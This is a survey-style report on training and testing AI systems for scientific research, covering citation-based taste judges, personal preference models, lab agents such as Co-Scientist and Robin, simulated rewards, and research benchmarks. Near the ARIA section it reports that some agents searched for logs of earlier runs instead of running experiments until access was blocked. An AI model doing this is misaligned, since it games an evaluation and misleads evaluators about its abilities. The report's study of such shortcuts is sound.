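The surprisal of the same result is 1 bit, because the agent thought the solid was equally likely to survive or dissolve. Suppose the last digit on the pH meter flickers at random among ten values. Reading that digit has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, more than the heating test, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because the digit gives no information about which metal is in the tube. Bayesian surprise therefore doesn't reward random noise, as surprisal and the curiosity reward both do.

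Another weakness is that the score ignores how much a belief matters. Finding out whether flask colour matters scores as high as finding out whether the water is safe to discharge, provided the agent was equally unsure about both. The score also depends on what the agent believed beforehand. If an agent gives a fact every biologist knows a probability of only 10%, then raises it to 90%, it scores 2.5 bits without discovering anything new. A bug in the analysis can produce an equally high score. An agent that searches thousands of results for the most surprising ones will tend to collect bugs and flukes, since sound results more often agree with what people already had good reason to believe.

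Ai2 built AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for surprising hypotheses, and used it in cancer research with scientists at Providence, a hospital group. Ai2 reports that without expert context, the system could find hypotheses that looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense, and that it became much more useful once the scientists added their own knowledge. This is an impression from a panel discussion, not a measurement, but Ai2 had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own system's shortcomings.

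One remedy is to combine surprise with a measure of value. IBM tried this in 2013 with Chef Watson, a program that invented recipes. It estimated a dish's novelty by how much the dish would shift the distribution of known recipes, a form of Bayesian surprise. It estimated value by how pleasant the dish should taste, based on flavour chemistry and people's ratings. By maximizing combinations of the two, the program found many recipes that chefs judged both new and pleasant.

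Science has no equivalent of a table of flavour ratings, but Krenn's project SciMuse tries to collect something similar. More than a hundred research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found AI-generated ideas. Psychologists usually describe interest as a response to something new and complex that still seems understandable. Yet even with over 4,000 rated ideas, Krenn and Champion say they cannot explain what makes one interesting.

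### Learning from citations

Developers can do without an explanation if they have enough examples of what scientists valued. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, take their examples from citations and call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they define the impact of a paper *p* as the citations it can expect over all future years:

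*I*(*p*) = Σₜ E[*c*ₜ(*p*)]

where *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations in year *t*. In support they cite the philosopher David Hume, who thought that good taste is what competent critics come to agree on, not whatever one person happens to like.

The method starts with 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million published up to 2024. Both papers in a pair come from the same subfield and about the same time, because older papers and papers in large fields collect more citations whatever their merit. One paper must also have at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap must be at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations make a valid pair, but papers with 100 and 80 do not, because the gap is only 20%. Physics supplies 83% of the pairs.

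The team then trains a judge, a language model that receives the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out its reasoning and names the paper it predicts has more citations. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and GRPO reinforces the correct attempts. The reward is verifiable because it depends on citation counts, which stand in for a quality that cannot be verified. One test pair consisted of a new algorithm for training language models and a method for generating training data, published a week apart in July 2025. The judge's written reasoning was that optimization algorithms stay useful longer than data methods, which change often, and it correctly chose the algorithm.

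Testing was stricter than training. The judge saw each pair twice, in both orders, and got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so a model that tossed a coin each time would score 25%. In the main test, the leading paper also had at least twice as many citations as the other. The most accurate judge, with 30 billion parameters, improved on every test:

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
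|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the main test, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. The judge led by 11 pairs in 1,000, too few to call it better. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, and the judge was ahead in mathematics and physics. Still, this training alone allowed a small, openly available model to catch up with GPT-5.4.

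The judge's training pairs stop at 2024, so the papers from 2025 test whether what it learned holds for later work. The original model was released in July 2025, however, and its training data might have included some of these papers. Tong and colleagues therefore looked separately at 194 pairs published from September to December, where accuracy also rose, from 69.6% to 81.4%. So the judge was not simply remembering which papers had done well. But the team counted citations in July 2026, when the 2025 papers were between about seven and nineteen months old. The test therefore shows that the judge can predict early success, but not that it can predict the lifetime impact in the definition.

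Finally, the team trains an idea generator and uses the judge to reward it. The generator receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight ideas for follow-up work, each as a title and abstract. Nobody can count the citations of a paper that does not exist, and it is easier to compare two ideas than to put a score on one. The judge therefore compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is its win rate within the group:

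*r*ᵢ = (number of wins of idea *i*) / (*G* − 1)

where *G* is the size of the group. If four ideas win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, they receive 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. GRPO then makes ideas like the winners more likely. The average reward is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are, so the reward teaches the generator to prefer the best of its own ideas but cannot reveal that the whole group is dull.

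Three language models, rather than scientists, judged the ideas by voting on which of two would get more citations. They chose the trained 30-billion-parameter generator's idea over its untrained version's for 81.5% of the starting papers, and for 83.0% of papers newer than those used in training. The same three models also served as competitors. Against them, the generator won 54.2% of comparisons, up from 30.3% before training, though it still usually lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

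To measure how much of this improvement came from citations, Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never seen the citation data. The resulting generator still beat the untrained version 73.0% of the time, or 70.5% with newer papers. Training the judge on citations therefore added about 9 to 13 percentage points, and the rest of the improvement came from having a language model pick winners at all. They also acknowledge that nobody has carried out any of the ideas.

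### Popularity and importance

Scientists cite papers by famous authors, papers on fashionable topics and papers with useful software, and they may ignore an important result for years. A judge trained on citations might therefore learn what is popular rather than what is important, and a generator trained by that judge would then favor popular topics. *TastyBench*, a December 2025 test that also used citations, found leading models poor at predicting how fast a paper would gather them, but suggested that citations may be a flawed measure of taste.

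Tong and colleagues tested whether fame or broad topic could explain the improvement. They collected 541 pairs of papers by the same computer scientist, from the same subfield and quarter, which removes much of the advantage of a famous name or institution. They built another 245 pairs from papers on very similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets, so these factors cannot account for the whole improvement.

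These controls don't cover everything that can make a paper popular. Two papers by the same person can differ in how catchy their titles are, or in whether other people can reuse their data. Tong and colleagues present the test on news and social media as a sign that the judge's taste generalizes, but one would expect the same result from a judge that had learned to spot popular papers. The conference reviews are better evidence, since reviewers are supposed to read a paper and assess its quality. However, those pairs were easy to judge because each matched a paper from the top tenth of a year's submissions with one from the bottom tenth.

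A deeper problem is that the judge learned from the abstracts of finished papers, which usually say what the researchers found. A scientist choosing a question does not have that information. The judge may therefore be much better at recognizing a valuable result than at recognizing a question that will lead to one. The generator could exploit this weakness, because its instructions ask for an abstract like that of a typical paper. An abstract that claims a large improvement may beat one that honestly proposes to look for it.

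A proposal can also address an important question but describe a study that could not answer it. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench to test whether language models can detect such flaws before anyone spends time and computing power on the study. It contains 1,099 real research proposals with labels derived from reviewers' comments, and experts separately judged 327 of them by reading only the proposal. Ho and colleagues argue that autonomous agents may produce flawed research on a larger scale if unsound proposals are not filtered out.

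### The taste of one researcher

Citations combine the preferences of thousands of people, who often disagree. Another line of work tries to learn what a single researcher likes. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 research requests and had five language models each propose an idea for every request. Two doctoral researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2. Three language models also rated them, and the study treats each of these models as a "researcher" with its own taste.

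For each rater, the team trains a reward model to predict the ratings, then uses it to train a small idea generator with 8 billion parameters. To stop the generator from winning through salesmanship, a separate model first rewrites every idea in neutral language. It removes promotional wording and unsupported certainty but is supposed to keep the scientific content. The reward model scores only the rewritten version, so persuasive wording in the original earns nothing. The full reward is

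*R* = *s*_taste − (*p*_faith + *p*_nov + *p*_feas + *p*_sig + *p*_coh) − *p*_fmt − *p*_len

where *s*_taste is the predicted preference. The five penalties in brackets each range from 0 to 1 and apply to ideas that misrepresent earlier work, lack novelty, are hard to carry out, would matter little even if they succeeded, or do not hang together. The last two punish a wrong format and excessive length. The penalty for misrepresentation also covers expected outcomes presented as established facts, which is the trick that an abstract-writing generator might otherwise learn.

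One request was for ideas about creating practice environments for AI agents that use tools. Before training, the generator proposed developing more complex, "dynamic, multi-agent" environments. After training to suit one of the language-model raters, it proposed a testable idea, which was to compare agents trained in environments with explicit rules and with implicit rules to see which held up better when conditions changed.

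The two human raters compared ideas from their personal generators with ideas from GPT-4.1, by then an old model, without knowing which was which. One preferred the personal generator in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Chance could easily produce margins this small. The language-model raters each judged 76 pairs and chose their own generators' ideas in 57% to 68% of them.

Gu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward and had one of the language-model raters compare the results with the full version. The rater preferred the full version to one without the quality penalties in 69 of 76 pairs, to one without the taste score in 51, and to one without neutral rewriting in 45. The last result might be luck. Neutral rewriting is still a sensible precaution, but this experiment does not establish how much it helps, and a rewriter that changed the content of an idea would introduce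 errors.

The most informative result may be how well each reward model predicted other raters' preferences. For the first doctoral researcher, the model trained on that person's own ratings ordered 77% of pairs correctly, and the model trained on the other researcher's ratings ordered 75% correctly. The models trained on language models' ratings scored only 54% to 67%. For the second researcher, they scored 46% to 62%, compared with 80% for the model trained on that researcher's own ratings. Some of the gap may arise because the models trained on language models' ratings also received a literature review. But if people's tastes are closer to one another than to a language model's, a vote by three language models is weak evidence that scientists would like an idea.

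Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, need far fewer ratings. They first score every proposal on six criteria that are the same for everyone: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. A researcher's taste is then a rule for trading these off. In its simplest form, the researcher prefers proposal A to proposal B if

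*w* · (*s*(A) − *s*(B)) > 0

where *s* is the list of scores and *w* the weight that this researcher gives to each criterion. Suppose A scores two points higher than B on novelty and two points lower on generality, and they are otherwise equal. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.7 and generality 0.3 gets 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.8 and chooses A. Someone with the opposite weights gets −0.8 and chooses B. Fan and colleagues add conditional rules for preferences that fixed weights cannot express. They start from weights learned from the wider community, then adjust them to the individual.

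Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons between proposals, which was enough for the method to capture sharply different tastes, including opposite choices between the same two proposals. In a separate interactive study, users were more likely to inspect, refine or pursue proposals placed high in their personal rankings. This suggests the rankings matched their interests, though a proposal that attracts attention may not lead to good research.

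The method also handles timing better than citation training on finished abstracts. During training, a "teacher" model can use evidence that emerged after the proposal, such as later papers. If the "student" model turns out to have given a proposal a high novelty score because of an unsupported claim, the teacher can tighten the scoring rules to demand more evidence. Software rejects any new rule that would reveal the outcome. After training, the student uses only what was known when someone had to choose.

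A personal model still has its owner's blind spots. If it proposes only what the researcher already likes, it will rarely suggest a question that the researcher would wrongly dismiss.

### Agreement with experts

A test on research proposals is much less encouraging than the citation results, which make AI look close to mastering scientific judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. AI safety is a hard case because much of it concerns the risks of future systems, so there is often no outcome to check.

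Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. At first the researchers hardly agreed. When one preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread the text. When a researcher felt strongly confident in a revised judgement, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

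The final test includes only the 92 pairs that a strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of pairs. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance.

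Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right on the other 18. That is well below chance, so it looks more like a consistent bias than a lack of ability. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, scoring only 48% at low effort, but most of the other models tested did not improve in the same way.

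The human benchmark deserves some scepticism too. The researchers had 90 minutes for their first look at 15 proposals, or six minutes each, plus an hour for discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Because a language model wrote all the proposals, the test also provides little evidence of how well models would recognize an unusually good human idea. The 77% applies only to pairs that at least one confident expert found clearly unequal, and experts agree much less on ordinary pairs.

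Models do much better at predicting citations because a citation count combines the decisions of many people, whereas each label in *TASTE* comes from one person. The citation judge also had hundreds of thousands of training examples and could see what each paper had found. A model helping a scientist choose among a few proposals in a young field would have none of these advantages. A model can therefore be good at predicting which papers will succeed and still be a poor guide to what to work on next.

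Being good at other kinds of work does not seem to close this gap either. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. There were too few pairs to rank these models reliably. But on this evidence, using one of them to choose between two safety proposals would work about as well as tossing a coin, and a laboratory would do better to ask an experienced colleague.

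## Learning when experiments are slow, costly or physical

A laboratory can run far fewer experiments than the training methods described so far require. Suppose a training run needs 10,000 graded attempts. If a program checks each attempt in a second, the checking takes less than three hours. If each attempt is a cell culture that takes three days, the run takes 82 years on one bench, or ten months on a hundred benches in parallel.

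Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, attribute recent progress in mathematics and program search to how easily results can be checked. A system in these fields can generate and score huge numbers of candidates, which has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Biomedical tests, by contrast, are slow and expensive, and each one answers only part of the question.

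Noise makes the shortage worse, because GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same task. Suppose one drug candidate's true score is 0.1 higher than another's, and a single measurement of either has a standard deviation of 0.2. Measuring each once would rank the better one first only 64% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the laboratory would have to measure each 22 times. If it picks the best of many noisy results, part of the winning score is probably luck.

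Laboratory experiments also tend to test something narrower than what the scientist wants to know. A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may still fail in a patient, because the body breaks it down too quickly or it harms other tissue.

Some laboratory work is closer to coding. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* explains why the company tested its models on Gibson assembly, a reaction that joins pieces of DNA. Unlike drug discovery, the reaction takes place in one tube at one temperature, involves no living cells that could behave unpredictably, and has a single quantity to maximize.

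### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

Google's Co-Scientist does most of its work before anyone runs an experiment. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* on 19 May 2026 alongside the Robin paper, describes a team of agents built on the Gemini language model. A scientist types in a goal, and a supervisor agent divides up the work. One agent drafts hypotheses from the literature, and another criticizes them with the help of web search. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debate, and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. Other agents group similar ideas, look for patterns in the wins and losses, and rewrite the hypotheses.

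Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer Co-Scientist worked, but the system assigns these ratings itself. In a small blinded test on 11 goals, experts ranked its output against that of three ordinary models. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

The laboratory tests are more informative. In the first, Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. Oncologists picked five of its 30 top candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, and the team tested these on cultured cells. Three of the five reduced the cells' viability. The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug. Its IC₅₀, the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, was as low as 2 nanomolar in most of the leukaemia cell lines and much higher in non-cancerous cells.

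An earlier clinical trial had given binimetinib to heavily pretreated leukaemia patients, with limited success, and Co-Scientist suggested using it in patients who had not yet had treatment. In a later analysis, however, the system singled out frail, heavily pretreated patients, a group similar to the one in the trial, because the drug avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungals.

For a second search, the team asked for drugs with no preclinical evidence against this leukaemia and gave the system no outside data or expert feedback. Experts again chose which candidates to test. Two of the three, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect. The third, KIRA6, blocks an enzyme that cells use to cope with stress, and its effect varied widely:

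| Cell line | IC₅₀ of KIRA6 | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM | 18 times more sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM | 1.25 times more sensitive |
| TK6 (non-cancerous control) | 180 nM | – |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM | 4.8 times less sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM | 9.7 times less sensitive |

KIRA6 was clearly selective for leukaemia cells in one of the four lines tested. In two others, a dose that halved the growth of the cancer cells would have inhibited the healthy control cells more. Clinical Laboratory International's trade-press account, *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug candidates* (2026), nonetheless calls the drug selective for leukaemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that it may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. That is a reasonable hypothesis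 to test next, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the KG-1a line.

The team also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist proposed. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs in most combinations worked better together than separately, while in KG-1a cells some of the drugs interfered with one another. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts selected three of the system's hypotheses, and two of the three drugs corresponding to those hypotheses reduced scarring in organoids, small laboratory-grown models of an organ.

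The hypotheses went through many revisions, but mostly in response to other agents. The second leukaemia search did not build on the results of the first.

### Robin's two rounds

Robin, built by the research organization FutureHouse, did use its first results to choose the next experiments. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, set it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The work proceeded in these steps:

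1. A literature agent called Crow reviewed the field. Robin hypothesized that it would help to boost phagocytosis, the process by which cells at the back of the eye take up and clear debris.
2. A second agent, Falcon, evaluated molecules that might do this, and people tested ten of them on cultured cells.
3. Finch, the data-analysis agent, found that a compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. It inhibits ROCK, an enzyme that helps regulate the cell's internal structure.
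4. Robin proposed measuring which genes the compound switched on. People ran the experiment, and Finch found more activity in *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells.
5. Using the first round of drug results, Robin proposed a second set of candidates. People tested them, and the best was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors already use for glaucoma.

Clinical Laboratory International reports that ripasudil raised phagocytosis 1.89-fold compared with cells that received only the solvent, and that *ABCA1* activity roughly tripled in the gene experiment. Thakur (2026) reports in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* that ripasudil was later found to raise *ABCA1* too. Thakur rightly treats the gene as only a clue to how the drugs work, since its activity could rise without causing the extra phagocytosis. Testing this would require blocking the gene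 and seeing whether the benefit disappears.

Rodriques and colleagues call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven" because Robin chose the hypotheses and experiments and analysed the data. People chose the disease, built the workflow and did all the bench work. Robin's developers estimate that it cut the thinking in one discovery cycle from about 900 hours of human work to less than two hours. That estimate excludes the experiments, in which the cells took as long to grow as before. The project took two and a half months from the first idea for Robin to the paper's submission.

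In a commentary in *Nature*, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine pointed out that the successful hypotheses of both systems largely recombine known facts. FutureHouse partly agrees. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, its team says the discovery is not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. Whether a hypothesis is original may matter little to patients, because a recombination that works is still useful, and a drug already in use for the eye can reach a clinical trial sooner than a new molecule.

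### Results in the prompt and results in the weights

When Finch analysed the cell data, Robin's language models could read its findings as text in the next round. The models' parameters, also called weights, did not change, so a new project would start without those findings unless someone supplied them again. Most laboratory agents use results in this way. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed protein-making experiments for robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks, read the incoming data and proposed the next batch, taking about an hour per cycle. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the robot scientist Eve, at Chalmers University in Sweden, now uses language models and automated reasoning to identify questions about yeast, recommend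 experiments and evaluate the outcomes.

Researchers have disagreed about whether language models learn from results in the prompt or just rely on what they already know. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested this on CRISPR screens, experiments that disable many genes to find the few that have a given effect on a cell. The study ran several language models from different developers with and without the results of earlier rounds, and all of them found more of the important genes when they could see the results. A narrower system trained specifically to adapt its choices to incoming results did better still, so training can help further.

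The best-documented recent case of training on laboratory measurements themselves involves a tiny model that uses no language. *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions* (2025) worked with a published set of 3,955 reactions of a type that chemists use to join molecules through a nitrogen atom. The model receives a requested yield and chooses three ingredients of the reaction. Its reward is

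*R* = −|*y*_measured − *y*_requested|

where *y*_measured is the yield that chemists had obtained with those ingredients. If the request is 80% and the chosen reaction gave 50%, the reward is −30. After 2,000 such rewards, GRPO had reduced the average error to 29.8 percentage points. A related method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers reached 29.9.

An error of 30 points is still large, but about 70% of the model's choices now fell outside the examples it had trained on for the task. It had learned from the measured yields to use ingredients missing from its original training, even though nothing in the reward favoured novelty. However, chemists had already run every reaction, so the model could look up each result immediately. Collecting 2,000 new yields would have taken much more work.

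*WeightLoop* (November 2026) comes closer to a live loop, in which a predictor selects which measurements to make and the results correct its weights. GPT-6 Astra, a leading language model, inspects the predictor to work out which parameters to edit, while the data determine the size of the correction. Each round recalculates the whole correction from the original model and all the measurements so far, so a bad early correction does not carry over into later ones. Here too, only the predictor's weights change, so GPT-6 Astra learns nothing lasting from the experiment.

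### Replacing real runs with a learned simulator

Training a full-sized agent on real experiments would take thousands of results. One way to run fewer experiments is to predict most of the results. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) tried this in August for agents that do machine-learning research. Their tasks came from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. A language model can generate many solutions at once, but each one normally has to run on its own processor, and these runs come to account for most of the cost of training.

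Yang and colleagues therefore use a second language model, called a world model, to simulate the experiment by reading each solution and predicting its score. The world model starts as a copy of the agent and does not change during training, so the agent cannot benefit from a stronger model's knowledge. Its predictions, like a rubric judge's scores, contain both bias and random noise. Overrating every solution by the same amount does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. But if the bias varies between solutions, the agent learns to write whatever the world model overrates.

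To correct this, the team also runs about 10% of the groups for real. Software uses the predicted and true scores from these anchor groups to fit a curve that never slopes downward. Suppose solutions predicted to score 0.8 really score about 0.5, and those predicted to score 0.4 really score about 0.3. The curve converts the predictions to these lower scores, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.2. The team refits the curve at every step because the agent's solutions change as it learns.

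The second correction gives the anchor groups extra weight in each update:

ρ = 1 + η² / η²_cal

where η² is the average squared error that remains after the conversion, and η²_cal is the same quantity at the end of a warm-up period. If the two are equal, ρ is 2, and one real group among nine simulated ones has 18% of the total weight. If the error grows ninefold, ρ rises to 10 and the real group's share to 53%. The less accurate the simulator becomes, the more the agent learns from reality.

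Yang and colleagues trained agents of two sizes and tested them on competitions they had not seen. The scores are average percentiles on the competition leaderboards, on two sets of tasks:

| Agent | Source of rewards | Processor hours | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Real runs | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| | Simulator only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
| | Simulator with anchor runs | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
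| 9 billion parameters | Real runs | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| | Simulator only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| | Simulator with anchor runs | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

The method cut the computing needed for training by factors of 3.1 and 3.4, which the study's summary rounds to "3–4×". The anchor runs added fewer than 20 hours to what the pure simulator needed, and more than made up for the quality it had lost. This improvement depended on the corrections. When the team mixed real and predicted scores without them, the agents did worse than with real runs alone. It is less clear why a mostly simulated reward beat a real one, and the advantage is only one to three points.

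The team also proves that the anchor runs can remove the damage from bias. The proof gives an upper limit on how far the trained agent falls short of the best possible score. With the simulator alone, this limit includes a term proportional to *B*², where *B* is the largest bias, and further training does not reduce it. The corrections divide the term by 1 + *T*/*T*₀, where *T* is the number of training steps and *T*₀ a constant, so it approaches zero as training continues. The proof assumes that training cannot get stuck far from the best score, which is optimistic for a language model. Because the curve never slopes downward, it cannot reverse the order of two solutions. If the simulator gives the worse of two experiments a higher score, the agent can learn the correct order only from the real runs.

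*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) similarly rewards an agent with predicted gains, basing the predictions on a set of real records. It also adds some of these predictions to the training pool as if they were real outcomes, which saves more runs but risks training on the simulator's mistakes.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 results from experiments on language models and asked 13 models to rank new experiments by how much each would help. The weakest model, with past results in its prompt, ranked the experiments better than the strongest model did without those results. In one case, records from other projects suggested that a change to the training algorithm would help, and a simple statistical method predicted a gain. The change made things worse because the new project already used a version of that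 algorithm.

None of these studies used a laboratory. Yang and colleagues say their method should work wherever a real run is expensive but its outcome can be predicted from what the agent has written. Code is often predictable in this way because it fully specifies what the computer will do. If the outcome depends on something missing from the simulator's input, the simulator's error stays high and the agent has to learn mainly from the few real runs, so the method loses most of its benefit.

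### ARIA's trials

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for trials of AI systems on real laboratory problems. According to ARIA's *AI in Science*, the agency received 245 applications and chose 12 projects, which share £6 million over nine months. They include work on Alzheimer's drugs, cancer vaccines, battery lifetimes and materials for displays. Each team takes on one problem that its system should be able to solve and another that it will probably struggle with.

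In October 2025, ARIA's chief technology officer asked in *Why we're exploring AI Scientists* (Rowstron, 2025) whether an AI system could work out why an experiment had failed and then design a better one. He also asked why results in the life sciences so often fail to reproduce. The cause may be natural variation between living things, or it may be "untracked parameters", conditions that nobody wrote down. An automated laboratory that logged every variable could help to tell these apart. These questions are still open, and on 21 November 2026 ARIA's list of updates contained no results from the 12 projects.

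The agency has published results from its own tests in simulated worlds, which avoid the difficulties of real equipment. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built an agent called Albert that had to discover the laws of five invented worlds by experiment. Each world had about five laws unlike those on Earth. Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world when it ran on GPT-5.5, and two when it ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, it found every rule with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. With either model, it found at most three of the five laws in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. These scores are generous because they come from the best of three runs and include no penalty for proposing false laws.

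In a second test, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, with a penalty for every experiment after the first 15. Each measurement contained random error but the final score did not, so an agent that trusted a lucky reading would lose points. Letting the agents write their own analysis programs helped surprisingly little overall. Gemini 3.1 found the best materials this way, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. In a real laboratory, where an experiment might take three days, GPT-5.4's approach could well be better.

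The agents showed a few signs of the recovery that Rowstron had asked about. In one run, a program that GPT-5.4 had written ran out of time, and the agent replaced it with a smaller one that improved the material considerably. But exceeding a time limit is an easy failure to diagnose. Rowstron and Chadha also found that some agents looked for the logs of earlier runs instead of doing their own experiments, until the team blocked access to them.

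### What written protocols leave out

In Albert's worlds, instruments always carry out instructions exactly. Bench scientists often argue that real laboratories differ because a written protocol leaves out much of what makes an experiment work. *AI Wet Lab Benchmarks*, a commercial blog post, notes that one batch of a reagent may behave differently from the next, a machine may have its own quirks, and only experience teaches what "mix gently" means. A model trained on text lacks that hands-on experience. PipeBio's *An AI Scientist that deserves the name* recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman spent a sabbatical in a biology laboratory and concluded that he was not a good biologist. His brilliance did not make up for a lack of manual skills, such as opening a test tube with one hand while holding a pipette in the other.

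Both pages come from businesses with an interest in the subject, and neither offers measurements. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a controlled trial that gave beginners laboratory tasks with or without help from the language models of mid-2025. The models did not significantly raise the number of people who completed all three core tasks, although many experts had expected a larger effect. This fits the argument that knowledge from text does not transfer easily to laboratory work. However, the people with AI help showed signs of doing slightly better on individual tasks, including some that call for tacit knowledge. For the models to have passed that knowledge on, some of it must exist in writing, perhaps in forum posts and troubleshooting guides. The models tested are now well over a year old.

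Robots could make more of this knowledge explicit. Someone has to give a robot a speed and a duration before it can "mix gently", and the robot can record both each time. But people still step in when the equipment goes wrong, as the title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, indicates. If the log records only that the robot resumed work, the next model trained on it won't have the most useful information, which is what they noticed and changed.

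## Testing whether the AI can do research unaided

Co-Scientist and Robin depended on people to choose drug candidates and do the bench work, so their results cannot show what an AI researcher would achieve alone. To find out, an evaluator has to withhold such help, or at least record each instance of it. Most tests of this kind use mathematics or AI research, because an agent can do all the work on a computer, and they differ mainly in who or what judges the result.

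| Test | Judge | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanically scored task | A program | The agent can improve a measure that people have chosen | Whether it could choose the question or the measure |
| Blind peer review | Reviewers who don't know which papers an AI wrote | The paper satisfies reviewers with limited time | Whether the findings are right, and how many other attempts failed |
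| Shadow evaluation | The authors of an unpublished paper on the same question | The agent can make progress that experts on the question respect | How it would do on other questions or with blinded graders |
| Open problem in mathematics | A proof checker | The agent has found a result that nobody had published | How it would do where no checker exists |

### Tasks with a mechanical score

The simplest test gives people and AI agents the same problem and has a program score both. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, did this with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts under the same conditions as agents built on leading 2024 models. Every agent did better than the people when both had two hours, but with eight hours the people were ahead and still improving quickly.

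Because the length of a task matters so much, METR then used it to measure ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long skilled people typically need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest measurements. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. However, the tasks have checkable answers, and a model still fails half the tasks at its horizon length.

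*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) comes closer to research by asking the agent to invent a new method. It uses five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. For each paper, it keeps the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the paper tried to beat, but removes the paper's own method. The agent's normalized performance is its score divided by the original paper's score, so a value of 1 means that the agent matched the paper's result.

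An agent built on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the paper's own method. In the others it tended to rush, manage its time badly and rely too heavily on weak hypotheses. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

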